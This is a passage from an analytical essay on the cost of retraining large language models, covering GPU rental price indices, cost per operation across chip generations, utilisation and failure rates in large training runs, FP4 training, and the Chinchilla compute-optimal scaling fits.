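Ornn's data are quite different. The venture capitalist Tunguz reports that Ornn's B200 index rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 about six weeks later. The H100 followed in May. Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market* reports a 63% rise in a month, based on Ornn's data, and LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows* (2026) gives a peak of $2.94 on 25 May, followed by a fall of 3 to 9%. So by spring the two companies roughly agreed that a B200 rented for about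 $5, but they disagree about the earlier price.

Percentage increases are especially unreliable here. In the autumn the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published a chart of Ornn's data, and two news reports on it disagree. Asianet Newsable reports that rents had risen since January by 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory. A Russian report, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), gives 54%, 111% and 143% for the same three chips, and 9% for the A100.

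Both mention a range of 9% to 143%. For the Russian report this is simply the rise since January. Asianet Newsable takes it as the amount by which rents exceeded what they would have been if they had declined steadily over a six-year life. That reading doesn't fit its own figures. If the H200's rent rose 160% while the comparison line fell, the gap between them must be more than 160%, yet the range stops at 143%. The Russian reading is the more coherent one, unless the figures come from different days, which is possible in a market where a rent can move 15% in a week. (a16z is also not a neutral party, since its crypto fund led Ornn's first large funding round.)

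The percentage change in rents depends even more on the starting date than on the source. According to the Russian report, H100 and B200 rents both fell to about 23% below their January level during the first quarter. An H100 rent that is 54% above its January level has therefore doubled since its low point. Rents in dollars are a safer guide than percentage changes, provided they measure the same thing.

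EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two hourly prices for renting an H100 in mid-October. An index of completed rentals stood at $2.74, and the median of 36 advertised on-demand rates was $3.53. The index covers neoclouds, companies whose main business is renting out GPUs, and gives more weight to larger rentals. The median includes offers whether or not anybody accepted them. A developer planning a large run should expect to pay closer to the index price.

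Individual list prices can be even higher. On 1 October, Nebius, one of the larger neoclouds, raised its on-demand H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 and its B200 price from $7.15 to $8.50 (Asianet Newsable, 2026).

By 28 November the H100 rented for $2.95 an hour, the H200 for $6.88, the B200 for $9.52 and the B300 for $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The article calls these implied prices and doesn't name the index, so they can't reliably extend any of the earlier series. Like the Ornn data, they show that the newest chips had become expensive relative to the H100.

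Posted prices over a longer period show the same trend. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) groups chips by age. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median price rose from $2.12 to $5.45 for chips released in 2024 or later and from $1.35 to $1.60 for the group that includes the A100 and H100, but fell from $1.77 to $1.06 for the oldest group. Some of the increase in the newest group comes from changes in which chips were listed each month, since that group includes both a gaming card and the B300.

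### Is the newest chip the cheapest per operation?

At a purchase price of $35,000, a B200 gives about 1.7 times as much peak FP16 performance per dollar as an H100 at $26,000. The B200's FP16 peak is 2.28 times the H100's, so renters pay less per operation with a B200 only if cloud providers charge less than 2.28 times as much for it.

A fair test needs rents for all the chips from one source on the same day. *Reference Rates for GPU Compute Markets* (2026), from the little-known price publisher CCIR, usefully separates three grades of service. Tier 1 is hyperscale capacity with the fastest networks, tier 2 is dedicated clusters and tier 3 is marketplace listings. The table converts CCIR's rents, and the later ones for the H100 and B200, into peak FP16 operations per dollar (peak FLOP/s × 3,600 ÷ hourly rent).

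| Prices | A100 | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCIR, tier 1, 26 April 2026 | – | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| CCIR, tier 2, 26 April | 0.48 | 0.99 | 1.23 |
| CCIR, tier 3, 26 April | 1.05 | 1.32 | 2.15 |
| CCIR, tier 1, 5 May | – | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| CCIR, tier 2, 5 May | 0.48 | 1.08 | 1.34 |
| CCIR, tier 3, 5 May | 0.88 | 1.39 | 1.35 |
| Nebius list, 1 October | – | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| EconoTimes, 28 November | – | 1.21 | 0.85 |

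*Peak FP16 operations per rental dollar, in units of 10¹⁸ FLOP.*

The A100 has the lowest rent but costs the most per operation wherever it appears. In tier 2 on 5 May, an H100 provided 2.2 times as many operations per dollar as an A100, and a B200 provided 2.8 times as many.

Whether the H100 or the B200 was better value changed during the year. In April the B200 was ahead in all three tiers, but nine days later its marketplace rent had risen from $3.77 to $5.98 and it had lost its lead in that tier. By the end of November it rented for 3.2 times as much as an H100, so the H100 delivered about 1.4 times as many FP16 operations per dollar. At Nebius's list prices in October, the B200 was still 20% ahead. I put limited weight on any one row, since CCIR's medians rest on 3 to 12 prices each and the November figures come from an unnamed index.

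Demand for memory may explain why the newer chips cost so much. The H200 differs from the H100 in its memory and is no faster at arithmetic, yet on 28 November it rented for 2.3 times as much. That memory matters greatly to companies that run large models for customers, but a training run that spends most of its time on large matrix multiplications gains much less from it. SemiAnalysis had observed in the spring that H100s could offer the best price-performance for training, while the newest systems suited running large models.

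Changing the number format can reverse the ranking again. The H100 and the B200 keep the same order in FP8, but the H100 has no FP4 mode. At November rental prices, a B300 in FP4 would provide about 1.9 times as many operations per dollar as an H100 in FP8, if the model trained well in FP4.

The price of computing depends as much on the grade of service as on the chip. On 5 May an H100 cost $6.88 an hour in tier 1 and $2.57 in tier 3. A run that fits on a few servers can use the marketplace, but one that spreads a model over thousands of GPUs needs the fast network, so its cost can't be estimated from cheap listings.

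### What "the same budget" covers

The same run can be validly priced in more than one way. On the figures above, an H100-hour costs $1.30 to an owner who keeps the chip busy and $2.95 to somebody renting in November 2026. Comparing an old run at the owner's cost with a new one at the market rent would hide more than half of any improvement. The owner's figure also omits the rent a company could have charged for its H100s instead of training on them. That forgone rent rose during 2026, even though the company's accounts show the same depreciation as before.

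The gap between using a cluster and buying one is wider still. Cottier and colleagues charge each model only for the share of the hardware's life that its training used up. They estimate that GPT-4's training cost about $40 million in hardware and energy, whereas acquiring the hardware would have cost about $800 million. Retraining on the same budget normally means spending the smaller sum, which is possible only for a developer who can rent the cluster or has other uses for it.

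Staff are the other large cost. Cottier and colleagues estimate that pay for research staff, including company shares, made up 29 to 49% of the cost of developing GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. Chips, servers and networking together made up 47 to 67%, and energy 2 to 6%. The models date from 2020 to 2023, and the estimates rely partly on guesses about how many people worked on each and what they earned.

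Cheaper computing does not reduce the wage bill. Suppose a project cost $100 million, with $40 million for staff and $60 million for computing. If the price of an operation halves and the wage bill stays the same, a second project with the same budget gets twice as much computing. If staff now cost $60 million, the remaining $40 million buys 1.33 times as much computing as the first project had.

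Experiments make it even more important to define what the budget covers. In *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025), Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and development. Only a minority of that $5 billion went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments and training runs for models that were never released.

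If a laboratory spent four dollars on experiments for every dollar on the final run, a later developer with the same total budget who copied the finished recipe could spend up to five times as much on the final run. That is more than the gain from any single generation of chips in FP16. A developer trying to improve on the recipe has to pay for experiments again, so they cannot count on this saving.

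## Idle chips, failures and restarts in a first run

GPT-3's V100s ran at about 20% of their peak speed, so the same GPU-hours could in principle have produced several times as much training. How much of that lost training a second run can recover depends on what caused the loss. Engineers who find a better way to divide a model among chips can use it in every later run, but chips will still break in the second run.

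### Utilisation since GPT-3

Published utilisation more than doubled within two years. Meta trained OPT-175B, a model of GPT-3's size, on 992 A100s at up to 147 TFLOP/s per chip, or 47% of the A100's peak (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022, *OPT*). *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) had already reported 52% in a test with a trillion-parameter model. Google's PaLM reached 46.2% on the company's own TPU chips, according to *MLSYSIM* (2026), which uses the figure to check a performance model.

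The highest figure for more than 10,000 chips comes from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes the company's training system. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) gives figures for Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024.

| Run | Chips | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM test, 2021 | 3,072 A100 | 52% |
| OPT-175B, 2022 | 992 A100 | up to 47% |
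| PaLM, 2022 | 6,144 TPU v4 | 46% |
| MegaScale, 175 billion parameters, 2024 | 12,288 of the A100's generation | 55% |
| Llama 3 405B, 2024 | 8,192 H100 | 43% |
| Llama 3 405B, 2024 | 16,384 H100 | 41% |
| Llama 3 405B, long texts | 16,384 H100 | 38% |
| Beam, pretraining, 2026 | 6,144 GB300 | 21% |
| Beam, texts of 32,000 tokens | GB300 | 14% |
| Beam, texts of 512,000 tokens | GB300 | 8% |

The newest run has the lowest utilisation. Each of Beam's GB300s delivered about 470 TFLOP/s, or 21% of peak, compared with 400 for an H100 training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips. The GB300 has 2.3 times the H100's peak but did only about 1.2 times as much useful work per second.

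The difference in model design probably explains much of this. Llama 3 is a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token. Beam is a mixture of experts, so its chips have to send each token to the right sub-networks and collect the results, with little arithmetic in between. Peak speed has also grown faster than memory bandwidth, which lowers utilisation on any newer chip. The two figures for long texts call for more caution because Reflection AI leaves attention out of its count. The omission made a difference of about 2% in pretraining, but the difference is probably much larger at 512,000 tokens.

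The Decoder's *GPT-4 could have been trained on 2012 GPUs* describes an Epoch AI simulator in which utilisation falls as training runs grow, and falls faster on the older V100 than on the A100 or H100. If the simulator is right, better engineering alone would not have raised utilisation on GPT-3's V100s to that of a modern dense run.

### Waiting, gaps and repeated arithmetic

A large model doesn't fit on one GPU, so engineers divide the work in several ways at once. Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices among GPUs, pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different GPUs, and data parallelism gives different texts to different copies of the model. The GPUs must exchange results, and they sit idle during the exchange unless the software schedules other computation for them.

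Small details can prevent this overlap. On Beam, a routine that rescales numbers between layers took up so much of each chip that the communication routines couldn't start. Reflection AI replaced it with another version, which shortened each training step by 10%. Collecting statistics about the model's health also took about 15 seconds per measured step, until the team combined many small messages into a few large ones and cut the time to about one second. A repeat on similar chips would start with both fixes in place.

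Pipelines cause a different kind of idleness. The GPUs with the last layers have nothing to do until the first texts reach them, and the GPUs with the first layers finish early. Engineers shorten the wait by cutting each batch into M micro-batches and by giving each GPU V separate chunks of the model instead of one. With P GPUs in the pipeline, the idle time relative to the useful time is:

> (P − 1) ÷ (V × M)

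With 16 GPUs in the pipeline, four chunks per GPU and 32 micro-batches, the gap is 15 ÷ 128, or 12%. Halving the number of micro-batches doubles it to 23%. Something similar happened to Llama 3 when Meta doubled the number of GPUs from 8,192 to 16,384 but kept the batch at 16 million tokens. Each pipeline received 16 sequences instead of 32, and utilisation fell from 43% to 41%.

A repeat run can reuse a better schedule. Narayanan and colleagues raised throughput more than 10% by giving each GPU several chunks of the model's layers. But idle time grows when a developer adds chips without enlarging the batch, and very large batches can make the model learn less from each token. A repeat that uses fewer, faster chips therefore has an advantage.

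Limited memory causes a third loss. The backward pass needs intermediate values from the forward pass, and when these don't fit in memory, the GPUs discard them and compute them again. Recomputing everything adds another forward pass, which raises the work from 6 to 8 FLOP per parameter per token, but MFU includes only the original 6. PaLM's chips ran at 57.8% of their peak, but only 46.2% counted as useful, so a fifth of the arithmetic was repetition. (The 52% from 2021 is a share of peak throughput and may include such repetition.) Llama 3 on texts of 8,000 tokens and Beam in pretraining recomputed nothing, so a repeat with enough memory can avoid this loss, except on very long texts.

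### What better software gained on the same chips

Jiang and colleagues ran the clearest test of how much engineering alone can improve training speed. They trained a model with 175 billion parameters on 12,288 GPUs, first with Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's widely used open-source software, and then with MegaScale, which builds on it. With the same batch size, utilisation rose by a factor of 1.34, from 41.2% to 55.2%. Training on 300 billion tokens would take 1.75 days instead of 2.37.

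The team also added its changes one at a time in a smaller test on 256 GPUs, and utilisation rose from 47.7% to 65.3%.

| Change | Percentage points gained |
|---|---|
| Computing attention and the next sub-layer side by side | 4.6 |
| Limiting attention to nearby tokens | 1.0 |
| Overlapping communication with arithmetic | 6.2 |
| Faster routines for attention and other operations | 1.7 |
| Data loading and removal of slow code | 1.1 |
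| An optimiser that tolerates larger batches | 3.0 |

Almost half of the gain comes from changes to the model or the optimiser, which count as part of the recipe. The remaining 9.0 points alone would have raised utilisation to about 57%, or 1.19 times the starting level. A developer who counts the whole 1.34-fold gain as engineering and then adds a compute multiplier for a new architecture risks counting part of the gain twice. Jiang and colleagues found that the recipe changes did not harm the loss, though they checked this on a model with 13 billion parameters. Their baseline was a several-month-old version of Megatron-LM.

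Some of ByteDance's losses became visible only at full scale. Certain machines took about 10% longer than the rest to do the same calculation. Every GPU waits for the slowest, so removing those machines raised utilisation by 0.7 points. In another run, utilisation fell week by week. The engineers traced the decline partly to garbage collection, a routine clean-up of memory that each process ran at its own irregular times. On Beam, Reflection AI made all processes run it together every 50 steps. Such knowledge passes easily between companies, so a team can use it without having done the first run.

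### How often runs stop, and for how long

OPT-175B is the best-documented example of a badly disrupted run, because Meta released the engineers' logbook. Over two months, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts, and the team removed more than 100 machines. Zhang and colleagues infer from the number of machines removed that there were also at least 70 automatic restarts. At 147 TFLOP/s per chip, training on 300 billion tokens should have taken about 25 days. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures*, a 2024 survey, counts more than 40 interruptions in one two-week stretch and attributes 56% of the total time to failures. That share is probably a little high, since 147 TFLOP/s was the run's best speed and slower training may account for some of the extra time.

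Meta had far better results with Llama 3. Its engineers recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days, of which 47 were planned, and still spent over 90% of the time on useful training. Only three needed significant manual work. Of the 419 unplanned interruptions, 268 came from faults in the GPUs or their memory and 54 from software bugs. (That makes the GPU share 64%. Meta prints 58.7%, because the percentage for one row doesn't match its count.)

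| Run | GPUs | Period | Interruptions | GPU-days per interruption | Time kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 992 A100 | 2 months | about 105 | 570 | about 44% |
| BLOOM | 384 A100 | – | 1–2 GPU failures a week | 1,300–2,700 | – |
| MegaScale, production run | over 10,000 | several weeks | over 100 | – | over 90% |
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 H100 | 54 days | 466 | 1,900 | over 90% |
| Beam | 6,144 GB300 | 21.9 days | 103 | 1,200 | 77% |

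BLOOM is an open model from an international group of researchers. The failure rate comes from *BLOOM* (2022). The GPU-days column shows the number of chips times the number of days, divided by the number of interruptions. The figure for Beam excludes the 1.7 days when the company used the cluster for other work.

The table makes it possible to separate the failures themselves from the response to them:

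> share of time lost ≈ (number of GPUs × time lost per interruption) ÷ GPU-days per interruption

On the figures above, an interruption delayed OPT by about seven hours on average, Beam by about 47 minutes and Llama 3 by at most 17 minutes. OPT's figure includes every other delay in the run, but even half of it would be far longer than the delays in the later runs. A repeat run can keep most of this time saving because it comes from better tools and procedures.

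Much of the time lost to a failure used to be spent detecting it. A GPU that waits for a dead network card doesn't report an error, and the standard software gives up only after about ten minutes. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes inspections that detect a crashed network card in 30 seconds and a lost GPU in 10 seconds. Reconnecting 2,048 GPUs took ByteDance another 1,047 seconds with the standard software, before its engineers rewrote that step. With these and other improvements, ByteDance spent 97% of a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs on productive training, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). On Amazon's own Trainium chips, automatic recovery raised uptime from 78% to 99%, according to *HLAT* (2024).

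Beam shows the same improvement within a single run. The median restart took 9.7 minutes to produce its first new step, but the average interruption lost several times that, because the run also lost work done since the last saved copy and some outages lasted much longer. Reflection AI saved up its fixes and installed them together before the last fifth of the steps. Goodput then rose from 73.2% to 92.3%. Retraining Beam at 92.3% goodput from the start would take a sixth fewer GPU-hours.

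Goodput also leaves out the slow period after each restart, which Reflection AI counts against utilisation instead. Beam's chips took a median of 34 minutes to return to 90% of their normal speed, and 19 times the run crashed again before it had fully recovered.

The failures themselves are harder to remove. If each GPU breaks down at a constant rate, a cluster with twice as many GPUs stops twice as often. *FFTrainer* (2025) estimates a 91% chance that GPU faults alone will stop a cluster of tens of thousands of GPUs within three hours. Operators can lower the rate by finding bad parts and keeping them out of the next attempt. NVIDIA did this on the cluster that trained Nemotron-H on 6,144 H100s, and *Nemotron-H* (2025) reports that the time between failures grew 3.3-fold.

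A cluster's condition can affect how often a job fails as much as its size does. *TrainMover* (2024) cites Meta's figures of 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 GPUs and 2.7 hours for Llama 3 on about 16,000. The larger job stopped about three times as often, but it would have stopped about 16 times as often if the failure rate per GPU had been the same. A team that rents an unfamiliar cluster to repeat a training run can't assume its failure rate will match the original run's.

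Faster chips reduce the number of interruptions because the same training takes fewer GPU-hours. At Beam's failure rate, GPT-3's 3.55 million GPU-hours would have about 120 interruptions. The same number of FLOP on GB300s would take about a twelfth of the GPU-hours and have about ten interruptions.

Protecting a run against failures also costs money. Reflection AI ran Beam on 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack and kept the other eight as spares. The spares did less urgent work until they were needed, but a developer with no such work would pay 12.5% more for each GPU-hour used.

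Very short repeats lose a larger share of their time to starting up. *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) finds that starting a job takes 0.2% of a three-week language-model run but 34% of a recommendation job lasting two and a half hours. The estimated cost of retraining a small model in an afternoon should therefore include start-up time.

### Loss spikes and bugs

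Training can also go wrong when the hardware is working. The loss jumps and doesn't come back down, so engineers return to an earlier copy of the model and try again with a different setting, losing the training done since that copy was saved. Zhang and colleagues had to do this repeatedly with OPT. Lowering the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters, usually got the run going again. They also tried a simpler optimiser mid-run, but progress soon stalled and they switched back. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) describes how the team behind Falcon-180B, another open model, went back to the last copy before each spike in the loss and skipped the next billion tokens of data.

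A repeat with the same code, data and settings should avoid most of these losses, because the team knows which settings failed. Following a published recipe is much less reliable. OPT largely copied GPT-3's architecture and settings, but its training loss still diverged, perhaps because the code and data were different. Training had become more stable by 2024, at least at Meta, which saw few loss spikes with Llama 3 and never had to intervene to stop a divergence.

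Bugs can go unnoticed for longer than unstable settings. In a discussion OpenAI published in April 2025, Sam Altman and three of the people who trained GPT-4.5 described several problems during the run that had looked unrelated. Most had a single cause, a rarely triggered bug in a PyTorch function that adds up numbers. Most such training uses the PyTorch software library, so fixing the function also helps later runs at other companies.

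Altman also asked how small a team could now retrain GPT-4, and the answer was five to ten people. This informal estimate from inside OpenAI assumes the company's current software and experience, and it does not cover the number of chips needed. If it is even roughly right, staff would cost much less than in the original project.

New hardware tends to bring new bugs. When Reflection AI moved to Blackwell chips, it found that a new attention routine gave incorrect results for the matrix size in its early designs, so it changed the design. An error in NVIDIA's communication library also made the job hang instead of stopping when a network card failed. Retraining on new chips makes the arithmetic cheaper, but some debugging has to start again, whereas a repeat on the original chips would keep every fix from the first run.

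### Training in 8 and 4 bits

Beam's GB300s trained mainly in 16-bit arithmetic, although their peak speed is twice as high in FP8 and about six times as high in FP4. A developer repeating an older 16-bit run could use those formats if the model still learns as well.

"FP4 training" does only part of the calculation in 4 bits. In NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), the chips round the inputs of most large matrix multiplications to 4 bits and add up the products in higher precision. The master copy of the parameters, the gradients and the optimiser state stay in 32 bits. Attention, the final output layer and about 15% of the other layers stay in 16 or 32 bits.

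A 4-bit number in this format can take only the values 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with a plus or minus sign. Each block of 16 numbers therefore shares an 8-bit scale factor that fits them to this range, which brings storage to about 4.5 bits per number. Each matrix also has a 32-bit scale factor. One very large value in a block would force the others towards zero, so the method first mixes the numbers to spread out such outliers. It also rounds gradients up or down at random, with odds that depend on how close each gradient is to the two nearest allowed values, so that the errors average out over many steps.

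NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in this way and compared it with a version trained in FP8, a format NVIDIA's researchers describe as widely adopted. The FP4 model's loss was less than 1% higher for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5% higher at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, it scored 62.58% and the FP8 model scored 62.62%. It did worse on programming, averaging 56.7% against 59.5%, though NVIDIA suspects the gap is partly noise.

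Later FP4 recipes narrowed the gap with 16-bit training. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compared the two over a trillion tokens. FP4 raised the loss by less than 1.2% for a dense model with 8 billion parameters and by less than 0.81% for a mixture of experts with 30 billion. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports an increase of less than 0.6% for a larger mixture of experts. Most of this evidence comes from NVIDIA, which sells the chips.

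A 1% gap in loss can still be equivalent to losing a large share of the compute, because loss falls so slowly as compute grows. If loss follows the curve L = a·Cᵇ + c, with an assumed floor c of 1.7 and exponent b of −0.15, and a 16-bit model reaches a loss of 2.00, then an FP4 model that is 1% worse has a loss of 2.02. The 16-bit recipe could have reached 2.02 with (0.32 ÷ 0.30)^(−1/0.15), or about 65%, of its compute, so about a third of the FP4 run's operations are effectively wasted.

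The speed-up is also smaller than the peak ratings suggest. Suppose large matrix multiplications take 80% of the time in 16-bit training and 15% of them stay in 16 bits. If the rest run six times as fast, each step takes 0.2 + 0.8 × (0.15 + 0.85 ÷ 6), or 43% of its former time. That is a speed-up of 2.3 times, or about 1.5 times after the loss penalty. On the same assumptions, FP8 would also make each step about 1.5 times as fast, so FP4 would have no advantage if FP8 didn't increase the loss. NVIDIA's nearly equal test scores suggest that this calculation may understate FP4's benefit. Its researchers also found that switching to 16 bits for the final phase reduces the gap. But their 2025 report focuses on accuracy and doesn't address actual running speed, so it doesn't show how much money FP4 saves.

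A developer also can't test an FP4 recipe with a short training run. When Agrusa and colleagues put every layer of the 8-billion-parameter model in FP4, training looked stable until it diverged after 300 billion tokens. The ranking of recipes kept changing until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker ones often looked better early on. Using FP4 to save money on a repeat run therefore adds a risk of having to restart it.

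### The most that utilisation can add

Raising utilisation from 20% to 50% on the same chips gives 2.5 times as much useful computing for the same GPU-hours. At the long-run rate of 41% a year, price-performance provides the same gain in about two years and eight months and could then provide it again, but utilisation could not. *Deep Ignorance* estimates that an H100 can reach at most about 80% of its peak, so a developer already at 50% could gain at most another factor of 1.6.

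How much a repeat run can gain from fixing inefficiencies depends on how efficient the first run was. Repeating GPT-3 at Llama 3's 41% utilisation would roughly double the useful work per unit of peak speed, while repeating Llama 3 at MegaScale's 55% would add about a third. OPT had little to gain from higher utilisation, but raising its goodput, the share of time kept, from 44% to 90% would have doubled its output.

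Retraining on the same budget usually also means moving to new chips, and the factor can then fall below 1, as in the drop from GPT-3's 20% to Beam's 13%.

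## Dividing the same compute between model size and data

OpenAI could have trained a better model than GPT-3 in 2020 with the same chips and number of FLOP. A fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, and later research found that the best ratio was closer to 20.

### Three estimates of the best split

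Other developers made the same choice. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind checked this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) by training more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They used three methods to estimate the compute-optimal split, the one that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute.

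In one method, the team trained models of various sizes for four different lengths of time and recorded the loss throughout each run. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they picked the model with the lowest loss, then fitted a curve to show how the best size grew with compute.

In another method, the team fixed the compute in advance at nine budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. For each budget, they trained models of many sizes, giving each one just enough text to use up the budget. As model size increases within a budget, loss first falls, because the smallest models can't make good use of all their text, and then rises, because the largest models have seen too little. The best size for each budget is the one with the lowest loss.

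The last method fitted a single formula for loss to the results of all the runs. Every method gives the best model size and the best number of tokens as powers of compute, N ∝ Cᵃ and D ∝ Cᵇ.

| Method | a (model size) | b (tokens) | Best size for Gopher's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at each point in training | 0.50 | 0.50 | 67 billion |
| Fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 | just over 60 billion |
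| Formula for loss, original fit | 0.46 | 0.54 | 40 billion |
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | 0.73 | 0.27 | – |

Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the earlier advice partly to the learning rate, which developers normally lower over the planned length of a run. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models and measured some losses partway through, when the learning rate was still high and the loss was therefore higher than in a run planned to end there. This made training on less text look less effective than it was and distorted the estimate of how data should grow with compute.

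### Gopher and Chinchilla

To test the new estimates, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with roughly the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters and used about 20 training tokens per parameter.

| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
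| LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| Natural Questions (facts from memory, five examples given) | 24.5% | 31.5% |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 29.5% | 43.6% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 79.2% | 80.8% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 81.8% | 81.8% |

Chinchilla did better in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. It also predicted text better in every part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. Hoffmann and colleagues put less weight on that result because Chinchilla was trained on over four times as much text, which may have included more of the test passages.

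Chinchilla also differed from Gopher in ways other than the split between size and data. It used a newer optimiser, AdamW, and kept a more precise copy of its parameters during training. Its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and its mixture of data were also slightly different. In a test on a model with 680 million parameters, AdamW and the more precise copy clearly lowered the loss. Some of Chinchilla's lead must therefore come from these changes, but DeepMind did not retrain Gopher with them to measure how much.

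A smaller experiment better isolates the effect of the split. Under Kaplan and colleagues' rule, the best model for 10²¹ FLOP has about 4.7 billion parameters. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, it has about 2.9 billion. The DeepMind team trained a model close to each size, with the same batch size, maximum learning rate and ratio of depth to width, and the smaller model finished with the lower loss. This confirms that the correction towards smaller models goes in the right direction, though the experiment used less than a five-hundredth of Gopher's compute.

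### Why size and data should grow together

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted is:

> L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with a model of unlimited size and unlimited training text, because nobody can predict every next word. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training text.

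To find the best split, replace D with C/(6N), since compute is fixed at C = 6ND, and set the derivative with respect to N to zero. This gives:

> αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At this point, making the model 1% larger lowers the loss by as much as the matching 1% cut in text raises it. Solving for N and D gives:

> N = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half. With ten times the compute, the optimal model is then about 3.2 times as large and is trained on about 3.2 times as many tokens, so the ratio of tokens to parameters stays the same.

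The first fit of this formula contained errors. It implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind's other two methods and Chinchilla itself pointed to 20. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the data for 240 runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph, then refitted the formula.

| Fit | E | A | α | B | β | Best tokens per parameter |
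|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 | about 70 |
| Corrected | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2,085.43 | 0.3658 | about 20 |

The DeepMind team confirmed that the cause was averaging the errors over all runs, instead of adding them up, when they fitted the formula. This made the numbers so small that the fitting software stopped before it had found the best coefficients. The printed paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the data term about 13% too large for a typical run on 100 billion tokens.

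Stopping early also made the results look far too precise. The original paper put the exponent a between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) reanalysed the published graph and found an interval over 40 times wider, centred on about 0.50. The uncertainty matters most for very large runs. At 10²⁶ FLOP or more, the corrected fit is consistent with 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

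The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter has held up well at the scales tested so far. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) found it nearly optimal for models trained on the Pile. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that DeepMind's stated model sizes differ by up to 15% from those given by a standard formula, but the best ratio stays near 20 with either set. Raising or lowering every model's parameter count by the same number has a larger effect, because it changes small models' counts by a greater percentage and so distorts the trend. Kaplan and colleagues had made an error of this kind by leaving out embedding parameters, which represent the tokens and make up much of a small model.

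### What GPT-3's split cost

With 20 tokens per parameter, D = 20N and compute is 120N². GPT-3's 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP would then train a model with 51 billion parameters (√(3.14 × 10²³ ÷ 120)) on about 1 trillion tokens. The corrected formula gives the losses below.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 as trained | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.14 × 10²³ | 0.059 | 0.132 | 2.009 |
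| Same compute, 20 tokens per parameter | 51 billion | 1.0 trillion | 3.14 × 10²³ | 0.091 | 0.084 | 1.992 |
| Same loss, 20 tokens per parameter | 40 billion | 0.8 trillion | 1.92 × 10²³ | 0.099 | 0.092 | 2.009 |

A better split lowers the loss by only 0.8%, but as with FP4 training, a small difference in loss corresponds to a considerable difference in compute. The configuration in the last row reaches GPT-3's loss with 61% of GPT-3's FLOP, a compute multiplier of about 1.6. The same calculation gives about 2.0 for Gopher, which was even larger relative to its training data.

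Estimates of about 3 for GPT-3 appeared soon after DeepMind's paper and used the printed coefficients, which give 3.0. The unrounded original coefficients give 2.4, so the rounding and the early stop each account for a large part of the difference between 3.0 and 1.6.

GPT-3 lost so little, even though its ratio of tokens to parameters was about 12 times too low, because near the optimal ratio the harm from shrinking the model almost cancels the benefit of training on more text. At GPT-3's compute, choosing 10 tokens per parameter instead of 20 wastes only about 3% of the FLOP.

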